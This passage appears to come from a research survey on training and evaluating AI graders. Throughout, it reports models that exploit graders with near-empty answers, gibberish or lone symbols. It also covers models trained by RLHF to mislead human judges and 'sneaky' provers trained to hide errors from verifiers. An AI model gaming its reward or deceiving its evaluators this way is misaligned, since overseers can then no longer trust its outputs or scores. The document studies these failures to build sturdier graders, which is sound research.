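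Larger models did not reliably have lower rates. Among Qwen2.5 models, the rate was lowest for the smallest, which hardly agreed with people. It rose for models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell for those of 7 to 14 billion, and rose again for the largest. Asking the grader to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

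Leaving the question out of the prompt, so the grader had only the answer and the reference, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B to below 5% on four of the five collections. On MATH, it fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. On the fifth, one of the two collections of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a grader often needs the question to judge answers of this kind.

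These rates conflict with the results in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, where the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected over 90% of near-empty and self-praising answers presented as schoolchildren's. The two studies used different questions and instructions, so the weakness seems to depend on the combination of model, prompt and question type. Most of the models in the table date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current graders make this mistake.

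### Repairing the grader

Zhao and colleagues fixed the weakness by adding to a grader's training data. They drew 20,000 questions at random from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which they labelled wrong. In a typical case, that sentence was only a statement that solving the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection. None of the added sentences matched the ten test strings. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the original and added answers together.

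The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the near-empty answers on average, and at most 2.9% for any combination of string and collection. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.90, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more answers. The larger version accepted 0.8%.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, though. An earlier grader, built from the same 7-billion-parameter model and only the original 160,000 answers, accepted just 1.1% on average, down from 12.6% before the model was trained as a grader. The added sentences helped most in that grader's worst case, where it had accepted 11.5%. The labels in the original set came from Qwen2.5-72B, the grader that had caused the collapse, but it graded full answers well enough to train a smaller model.

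Gupta and Joshi note that the repaired grader was tested only on fixed answers and that nobody had trained a model on its verdicts. They also review a related experiment that did include training. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu trained models on the verdicts of a yes-or-no grader. In 5 of 10 runs on MATH, the model collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so whether a model found the weakness was partly luck. After the researchers retrained the grader on strings known to fool it, none of the runs that had collapsed this way did so again. But a new search found strings that the retrained grader accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

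Truncated answers also teach a grader only to reject answers without content. It would not learn from them, for example, that Earth's tilt barely changes a hemisphere's distance from the Sun.

### A more accurate grader can be a worse teacher

Huang and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based checkers with language models trained to grade mathematics. The rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected between 7% and 14% of correct ones. The language-model graders were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but using them as a source of reward gave worse results. After about 450 training steps, the reward from a trained grader and the model's true accuracy began to diverge, because the model had found answers that the grader wrongly accepted. With a rule-based checker, the model ended below its potential, but its reward did not diverge from its accuracy in this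 way.

This fits the direction in which each kind of grader usually errs, because false acceptances harm training more than false rejections do. Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments on code in which false acceptances did more harm even when the errors were random and J was the same. At a J of 0.3, models trained with mostly false rejections scored 16.0 and those trained with mostly false acceptances scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for models trained with perfect verdicts.

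Huang and colleagues found that simple patterns could fool trained graders in up to 77.9% of cases when the graders wrote out a verdict in words, but graders that only output a score resisted them.

### When the grader checks a list of criteria

Rubrics let developers train models on questions with no single right answer, such as medical advice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric scores from weaker and stronger graders, and used a panel of leading models to decide which criteria each answer met. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak grader marked as met 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria that the panel judged unmet.

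These rates understate the problem during training. In the medical runs, 39% of the criteria newly credited by the weak grader were credited wrongly at first, and this rose to 65% by the end. A model probably makes the easy, genuine improvements early, and the remaining points are easier to win by satisfying the grader than by satisfying the criterion.

A strong grader showed no such trend. Even so, when graders compared answers without the rubric, they preferred those of the original, untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The strong grader had applied the criteria properly, but the criteria did not capture everything that makes an answer good, a problem that a better grader cannot fix.

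Another study in the survey built eight known biases into rubric graders and measured how long models took to exploit them. Models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A short trial run can therefore miss a weakness that a longer one would expose.

### When people are the graders

The same thing can happen when the reward comes from people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's judgements, usually through a model trained to predict them. They gave people a few minutes per answer to decide whether the models had answered reading-comprehension questions and programming problems correctly. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, training made their answers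 more convincing but no more accurate, and people accepted a larger share of the wrong ones than before.

Those models are now old, and the people worked under time pressure, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems or to experts who take their time. A 2026 study of automated graders for open-ended writing, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, found something similar. Models learned to exploit graders that answered immediately, whatever the grader's size. Graders that reasoned first held up better on their own scores, but the trained models' answers then also fooled the stronger model used as the standard of truth. When that happens, comparing the reward with the standard will not reveal the problem.

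### When an imperfect grader is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*. They trained models to write code, graded by tests, and flipped some verdicts at random. When they flipped the verdicts for whole groups of answers, up to 15% of groups, the best result stayed within 2 points of training with correct verdicts. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH, against 75.9% with correct verdicts. At 50%, where J is 0, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

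The flips in these experiments were random, so no way of answering could trigger them. The results also depended on how the researchers introduced the errors. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual answers, instead of whole groups, lowered the scores of Plesner and colleagues' models by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because flipping a whole group gives equally wrong answers equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them, while flipping one verdict rewards a wrong answer over the others. When the researchers replaced the artificial errors with a real grader, a small language model, training stalled at a best reward of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a larger grader.

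Natural errors can also be harmless if the model can't exploit them, or doesn't. One group trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the model did not drift towards the programs that the tests wrongly accepted. Accuracy fell more when Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. It dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. The loss was gradual because learning a wrong answer to one question doesn't give the model a trick that works on the next.

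An imperfect grader is therefore most likely to be good enough when its J is well above 0 and its false acceptances share no feature that a model could reproduce. The model being trained also matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of verdicts, which leaves a J of 0.4 and should only have slowed its learning. The survey reports that in Yan and colleagues' experiments, training with graders that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

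Much of this evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, few use a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most train on mathematics. The survey also describes a risk that few of these studies measured. Training makes the model a better writer, and graders catch fewer of the errors in better writers' answers, so J may fall during training even if the model never learns to trick the grader.

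## Can a language model be trained to tell correct answers from plausible ones?

When a model trains on a grader's verdicts, its answers get harder to judge while the grader stays the same. Developers can respond by training the grader too. Trained graders often beat untrained ones on test sets, but a grader can do well there by learning what wrong answers usually look like, which does not help it catch new kinds of errors.

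### How the training works

To train a grader, a developer needs questions, answers, and a label marking each answer correct or wrong. In the simplest design, the grader outputs the probability that an answer is correct. A formula called the loss measures how far this probability is from the label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the grader gave to the true label.

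Suppose a pupil writes that summer comes because the tilt brings the hemisphere closer to the Sun, and the label is "wrong". A grader that gives this answer a 90% chance of being correct gives "wrong" only 10%, so its loss is 2.3. A grader that gives the answer a 20% chance of being correct has a loss of 0.22, and training will change that grader much less.

A grader like this gives its score or verdict immediately. Other graders write out their reasoning first and end with a verdict. A developer can train these by having the model judge each labelled answer several times, then training it on the judgements that end in the right verdict. Reinforcement learning also works, with a reward for each verdict that matches the label. Neither method checks the reasoning, so both can reinforce bad reasoning that leads to the right verdict.

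*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports an early success from OpenAI. The researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems, and labelled a solution correct if its final number was right. They then trained a second model to predict these labels. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the researchers kept the one that the second model scored highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion and no grader.

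The method had two weaknesses that later work has had to deal with. The labels marked a solution as correct if it ended in the right number, even if the working was faulty. Accuracy also rose only until the grader was choosing among about 400 solutions, then fell. A larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the grader scored very highly.

### Training a grader to compare answers

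In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained graders for the narrower task of comparing an answer with a reference. They collected more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Three Qwen2.5 models graded every answer, and the researchers discarded those on which all three agreed, because they were too easy to be useful. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, then graded the rest with several prompts. If its verdicts agreed, the researchers added the answer to the training set with that verdict as its label. People labelled about 5,000 of the remaining answers, and 2,817 of these became the test set.

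Labelling answers by giving DeepSeek-V3 different prompts is cheap, but the model sometimes makes the same mistake with every prompt. Experts therefore checked 5,000 labelled answers and sorted the errors into more than 20 types. One type was accepting an equivalent formula when the question had asked for a simplified one. The researchers wrote new training examples for each type. They also had DeepSeek-V3 restate reference answers in up to three equivalent forms, and used algebra software to confirm that the forms were equal.

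The table gives accuracy on the test set. The average covers all four subject areas.

| Grader | Mathematics | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 80.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4% | 92.8% | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1% | 95.1% | 90.8% |

CompassVerifier-7B is a trained version of the model in the first row and scored 30 points higher, but training probably added less than that. The test set consists mostly of answers on which the Qwen2.5 models gave conflicting verdicts and DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, which lowers those models' scores. GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison because it wasn't used to select the answers. All the models also had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which may have held back the general-purpose ones. Most of the gain came from the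 ordinary training set. The 7B grader still reached 84.0% without the extra formulas and the examples based on known errors.

The skill carried over to the hard set that Yan and colleagues built, where a grader that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. CompassVerifier-32B scored 89.7% with its own prompt and 86.8% with Yan and colleagues' prompt. Two other families of trained graders gave no usable verdicts with the unfamiliar prompt. The skill carried over less well to the complicated mathematical answers in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, where trained graders, including CompassVerifier, did worse than a small general-purpose model.

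Liu and colleagues also used their graders to reward a model during training. Qwen3-4B-Base got 34.1% of a set of MATH problems right before training and 63.1% after training with Math-Verify. It reached 82.2% with CompassVerifier-7B and 81.6% with Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model not trained to grade. The specialised grader's main advantage over a good general one was therefore that it was smaller and cheaper to run.

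### More accurate, but easier to fool

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as a grader by keeping its correct judgements, as described above. They compared it with the original model and with graders that other groups had trained, measuring both accuracy and resistance to tricks. The graders' task was to recheck mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

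The researchers then tested each grader on worthless answers of 13 types, such as a lone symbol, gibberish, or a sentence saying that the answer is correct. The last column of the table gives each grader's highest acceptance rate among the six types in the paper's main comparison.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct | Worst trick succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
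| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not trained to grade | 49% | 68% | 25.5% |
| The same model, trained to grade | 62% | 73% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier, reasons first | 86% | 90% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B, gives a verdict at once | 78% | 90% | 1.1% |

The trained version was better at ordinary grading but accepted more of the worthless answers in five of the six types. The exception was gibberish, which it accepted 10.6% of the time, down from 20.8%, but this was still often enough for a model to discover during training that gibberish could pass. In the training run described earlier, where the reward rose above true accuracy, the model had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text.

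In that experiment, a rule-based checker marked every answer and the language model rechecked the rejected ones. The trained model's best average score on six mathematics tests was 55.6%, hardly better than the 55.0% from the rule-based checker alone. With the original reasoning model as grader, without the extra training, the score was 57.3% and the reward stayed close to true accuracy. It is odd that the reward stayed accurate, since the original model also accepted 23.6% of lone symbols. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model they were training was too weak to find the loophole. Chance may also have played a part, as in the experiments where only half the runs collapsed.

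Huang and colleagues recommend graders like xVerify that give a verdict immediately, because text designed to mislead can steer a grader's reasoning. When they trained a model with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's reference marks throughout. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the graders also differed in their training data and original models. Qwen2.5-72B reasoned first and accepted at most 1.3% of any of the six types, although it had accepted two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' near-empty answers. In the study of open-ended writing described earlier, graders that reasoned first resisted exploitation better. The findings may differ because comparing a short answer with a reference answer takes less reasoning than judging open-ended writing.

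### Training a grader to find errors in proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check, so the grader has to find any errors itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The grader had to list the problems it found in a proof and then score it. If it followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

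Under this reward, a grader could earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, the experts also scored the grader's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those scores. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the second model also measured this improvement, so the rise may partly reflect the grader learning to write criticisms that this model scored highly.

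The researchers next used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and the grader needed harder examples to learn from. To label these examples automatically, the system had the grader analyse each proof several times and the second model check every flaw the grader reported. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survived the check, that score became the proof's label. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the label was 1. The system discarded the remaining proofs or passed them to an expert. The last two rounds of training used only automatic labels. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figures.

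The paper's best evidence comes from contests. For the hardest problems, the final model wrote and revised proofs until one passed all 64 of its own checks or it ran out of attempts. Experts then marked the best proofs. They judged that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs for all the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. This shows that the grader seldom rejected correct proofs on those problems, but not what share of flawed proofs would also have passed.

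Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured that share for general-purpose models. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked 888 machine-written proofs of problems from university courses, the qualifying exams that doctoral students take, and textbooks. The models then judged the same proofs. These are some of their error rates:

| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | J |
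|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 0.34 |

The rates are higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because the researchers favoured proofs that a smaller model judged inconsistently across repeated attempts. Even so, several leading models of mid-2026 accepted about half or more of the flawed proofs in a set designed to be plausible. Graders also rejected some flawed proofs for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs, but only 55.1% when Kong and colleagues also required it to find the right error.

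They trained a grader for new proofs from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which did as badly as gpt-oss-120b in this test. Experts read each of about 2,000 proofs to the end and marked which errors were fatal and which were easy to repair, because the first slip in a proof is often harmless. Most of these proofs were flawed, so a grader trained on them alone would have learned to reject too many proofs. The researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added to the training data about 1,200 repaired proofs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted. Some of these were probably still wrong, since both models accept more than a quarter of flawed proofs in the table above.

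The finished grader judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges it correct every time. Its F1 score on proofs it had not trained on was 82.1 out of 100, well above GPT-5.5's. But the training proofs were attempts at the same 245 problems the grader was built to mark, so the score doesn't show how well it would judge proofs of new problems.

### Learning from an opponent

The proof graders trained on errors that models had made by accident. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a grader on errors that another model had written to fool it. They worked at OpenAI with school mathematics problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions. The smaller one, the verifier, scores them. In the main experiment the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, measured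 by the computing power used to train each model originally. The game runs in rounds:

1. The prover writes solutions to problems whose answers are known. A program labels each solution by comparing its final number with the known answer.
2. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and learns to give the correct one the higher score.
3. The prover trains on the verifier's scores in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that score well. In the "sneaky" role it earns them for wrong solutions that score well.
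4. A fresh copy of the verifier trains on a mixture of solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the prover starts again against the new verifier.

The verifier's loss depends on the gap between the two scores. If the correct solution scores 2 and the wrong one scores 0, the formula gives an 88% probability that the verifier has ranked them correctly, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training also includes a small penalty that keeps the scores close to zero.

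The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem. A below-average solution gets −1. For an above-average solution, the reward is the margin above the average if the solution fits the prover's role, and the negative of that margin if it doesn't. A wrong solution with an above-average score therefore gets a positive reward in the sneaky role and a negative one in the helpful role.

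Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover could write any solution at all, then in the game's stable outcome the helpful prover would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every wrong one. Real models do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so the researchers had to measure what happened in practice.

The verifier generally became harder to fool from round to round. The researchers tested this by training new provers only to deceive it, using three different reward formulas, and counting the training steps they needed. After the initial round, none of these attackers fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could more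 easily imitate the verifier's mistakes. When the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable.

Early sneaky solutions rambled and contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often hid a single error in otherwise sensible work. In one late solution, two flatmates share the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, at 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from that mistake.

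People also checked some of the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. The main test had 75 participants and nearly 16,000 judgements. Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions long and hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately. When the prover was trained in the game, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, and by the end they did about as well as on the original model's solutions. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct.

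People judged the sneaky solutions less accurately from round to round, so the game was also training the model to deceive better. This result is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The verifier could also learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of judging whether it was correct, because the helpful prover's solutions were mostly correct and the sneaky prover's mostly wrong. In the early rounds, a very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly by surface features. By the last round, the classifier did little better than chance, so the verifier had to rely on something else. With a different reward formula, the two styles stayed distinct and the sneaky prover's task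 did not consistently become harder.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tackles the loss of accuracy by leaving the model that solves the problems unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The solutions lost no accuracy and, in the researchers' own impression, became easier to follow, but they leave a study with human readers to future work.

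### Where the labels come from

Prover-verifier games need a known answer for every training problem, and proof graders need experts. Labels are scarcest for the hardest questions, so it would help if a model could learn from easy ones.

Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested how well they answered hard ones. On university-level science, training on questions for eight- and nine-year-olds worked almost as well as training on university questions, and training on secondary-school questions worked just as well. Hard questions are expensive to label and their labels contain more mistakes, so easy questions can be the better choice for a fixed budget. In one version of the experiment, Hase trained only a small classifier on top of the model, a method researchers also use to look for signs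 of correctness inside a model.

Hase's models answered questions rather than grading other people's answers. A few easy examples may be enough to show a model what kind of output the researcher wants, and it can then use knowledge it already has. A grader could benefit in the same way on a subject it knows well, but the examples cannot supply knowledge it lacks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study consistent with this limit, in which a grader with no reference answers wrongly rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. The study did not compare easy with hard training data, so it does not settle whether a grader trained on easy answers would do worse than one trained on hard ones.

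Developers can also take labels from other models. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes having several models grade each proof, using their agreement as the label, and having people audit a share of the results. This reduced the annotation work more than twelvefold. CompassVerifier and DeepSeekMath-V2 used similar methods. Agreement filters out mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes that all of them make. If every labelling model accepts the explanation that the tilt brings a hemisphere closer to the Sun, the label will be "correct" and the new grader will learn to accept it too. The audit has to catch such cases. Human labels can also be wrong. A study that Gupta and Joshi cite found errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large and widely used set of marked solution steps.

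Researchers can also create wrong answers whose errors are known. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, gave a language model a correct proof, its marking scheme and a target score, and had it plant errors that would lower the proof's score to the target. The model then criticised and revised its work until the errors matched the target score. Two experts marked each of 50 such proofs out of seven, and about 83% of the target scores were within one point of the experts' marks. On a separate set of 48 proofs with errors planted by people, none of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts' marks as closely as the experts agreed with one another. The researchers report that training a grader on the model-made proofs improved its agreement with experts. However, planted errors may differ from those that strong models make naturally, because they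 start from a correct proof and a planned loss of marks.

*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A proof in ordinary language counts as correct if its formal version passes Lean's check and a language model confirms that the two versions match. A small grader trained on 10,264 such proofs beat one trained on 70,502 examples from PRM800K on four of five reported scores, by 5 to 18 points, and trailed by 10 on the fifth. Lean's check is very reliable, so the remaining doubt is whether the formal version means the same thing as the original. Most explanations outside mathematics have no formal version to check.

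### Closing a loophole or learning the subject

Training a grader on examples of a known trick reliably stops that trick. Zhao and colleagues retrained a grader on truncated answers, and it then accepted almost no near-empty ones. Ding and colleagues trained a school grader on shuffled answers, and it resisted several other kinds of fake as well. But training does not protect a grader against every trick. New searches found strings that fooled a repaired grader, and Huang and colleagues' grader became easier to fool as it became more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues have stronger evidence that training can work, because their verifier withstood models that kept searching for its weaknesses. However, those models all came from the same family and wrote solutions to school mathematics problems.

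Judging correctness on new questions is a different skill from resisting tricks. CompassVerifier shows that a model's ability to compare answers with a reference carries over to new questions, at least when the answers take familiar forms. The model needs little knowledge of the subject because the reference supplies it. Older automated graders of school answers did less well even with a reference. Before the attack, Filighera and colleagues' T5 grader was already about ten points less accurate on new subjects than on familiar questions.

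The proof graders have come closest to judging correctness without a reference. In Shao and colleagues' work, experts confirmed solutions to an undergraduate competition, although the training problems came mostly from school olympiads and similar contests. The method therefore extended beyond its training problems, but only within one subject and one style of argument. Gupta and Joshi report a problem with graders that score individual steps of a solution. A model trained on the scores of one such grader lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its solutions, so much of what it had learned to produce was wording that the grader scored highly.

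None of these experiments trained a grader on one subject and then measured how many plausible wrong answers it accepted in an unrelated one when it had no reference answer. A simple test would be to train a grader only on mathematical proofs and then have it judge explanations of the seasons. To pass, it would have to reject the claim that summer comes when Earth is closer to the sun, and accept the explanation based on direct sunlight, more reliably than it did before training.

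## Does a language model represent whether an answer is correct?

A grader trained on proofs would be more likely to judge explanations of the seasons correctly if the language model it was built from already distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Training would then only have to connect that distinction to the verdict. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model computes its output from the last layer's activations. A model's activations may therefore contain information useful for grading even when its verdict is wrong.

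To test whether a model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, researchers can ask it for the probability that an answer is true, or they can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability.

Either signal would be most valuable for answers that nobody can check. Suppose a teacher can check a model's answers about the seasons and the tides but not about the insides of stars. She trains it to be accurate on the first two subjects. On stars she can only reject answers that look wrong, such as those that contradict themselves, so she is training it to be plausible. She would be satisfied with a model that gives true answers on all three subjects, but also with one that gives true answers on the first two and merely convincing ones about stars. To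 tell these models apart, she would need a sign of correctness that she could learn from the first two subjects and that still worked for stars.

### The model's own estimate

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models could estimate the chance that their own answers were right (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)".

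Such a number is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers rated at 70% are correct. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on answers taken from multiple-choice tests, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. It did worse on answers it had written itself. With no marked examples in the prompt, most of its estimates were close to 50%. With 20 examples, its estimates were reasonably calibrated, and answers it rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. Models of every size were better at separating correct from incorrect answers when smaller models had written them, which fits Zhou and colleagues' later finding that strong writers' errors are harder to catch.

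Kadavath and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. They evaluated the classifiers with AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares a classifier trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks.

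| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia helped a lot with arithmetic but only a little with stories. Neither classifier had trained on school mathematics, and the one with more varied training did better on it. But a classifier that processes only the question may have learned which questions are hard for any model, and that would not help a grader choose between two answers to the same question.

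### Recognising a flaw without explaining it

A model may also be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained each of their models to summarise a passage, say whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They then had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary was flawed. The other used the model's written criticisms, after people had checked how valid and serious each one was.

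Both methods usually picked better summaries than chance would. The model's estimate worked better than its criticisms, by about the same margin for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. Results varied across four artificial tasks. The estimate did better on a kind of logic puzzle, but the criticisms did better on addition and on a reading-comprehension test.

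The criticisms had a small advantage in this comparison, because a model could guess at flaws and people would discard the bad guesses. The estimate may also have had an unfair advantage. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could have recognised a particular annotator's style and learned that this person's summaries tended to be flawed. The model would then have nothing more to explain, because its estimate would rest on a surface feature.

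### Finding a probe without labels

The obvious way to train a probe is with answers labelled correct or wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train one without labels by using the fact that a yes-or-no question cannot have both answers, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to 1.

Take the question "Does the Earth's tilt cause the seasons?" The method writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and collects the model's activations for each version. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss:

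(*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))² + (the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no))²

The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from satisfying the first by always outputting 0.5. With 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. With 0.5 for both it is 0.25, and with 0.9 for both it is 1.45.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across ten question sets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, so it cannot determine whether a high number means true or false. Burns and colleagues reported whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, so the method used some label information.

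They also started the prompt with wrongly answered questions to lead the models into error. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like a model giving wrong answers while its activations still indicate the right ones. However, starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prompt may have confused the model without misleading it.

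Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logic doesn't single out truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when a question mentions clouds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. The same holds for any other property that a question either has or lacks.

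The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested whether training finds them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. The method often learned to detect the added word, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied and gave her opinion of each review. The probe learned to predict Alice's opinion. The activations still contained information about the review, but the method picked up whatever was most prominent.

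### Models trained to give wrong answers

Training probes with labels avoids part of this problem, and Mallen, Brumley and colleagues mostly used such probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They created a clear conflict between a model's output and the right answer by training 96 models, eight for each of 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, the first digit of Bob's sums was one too high, so 37 + 15 came to 62.

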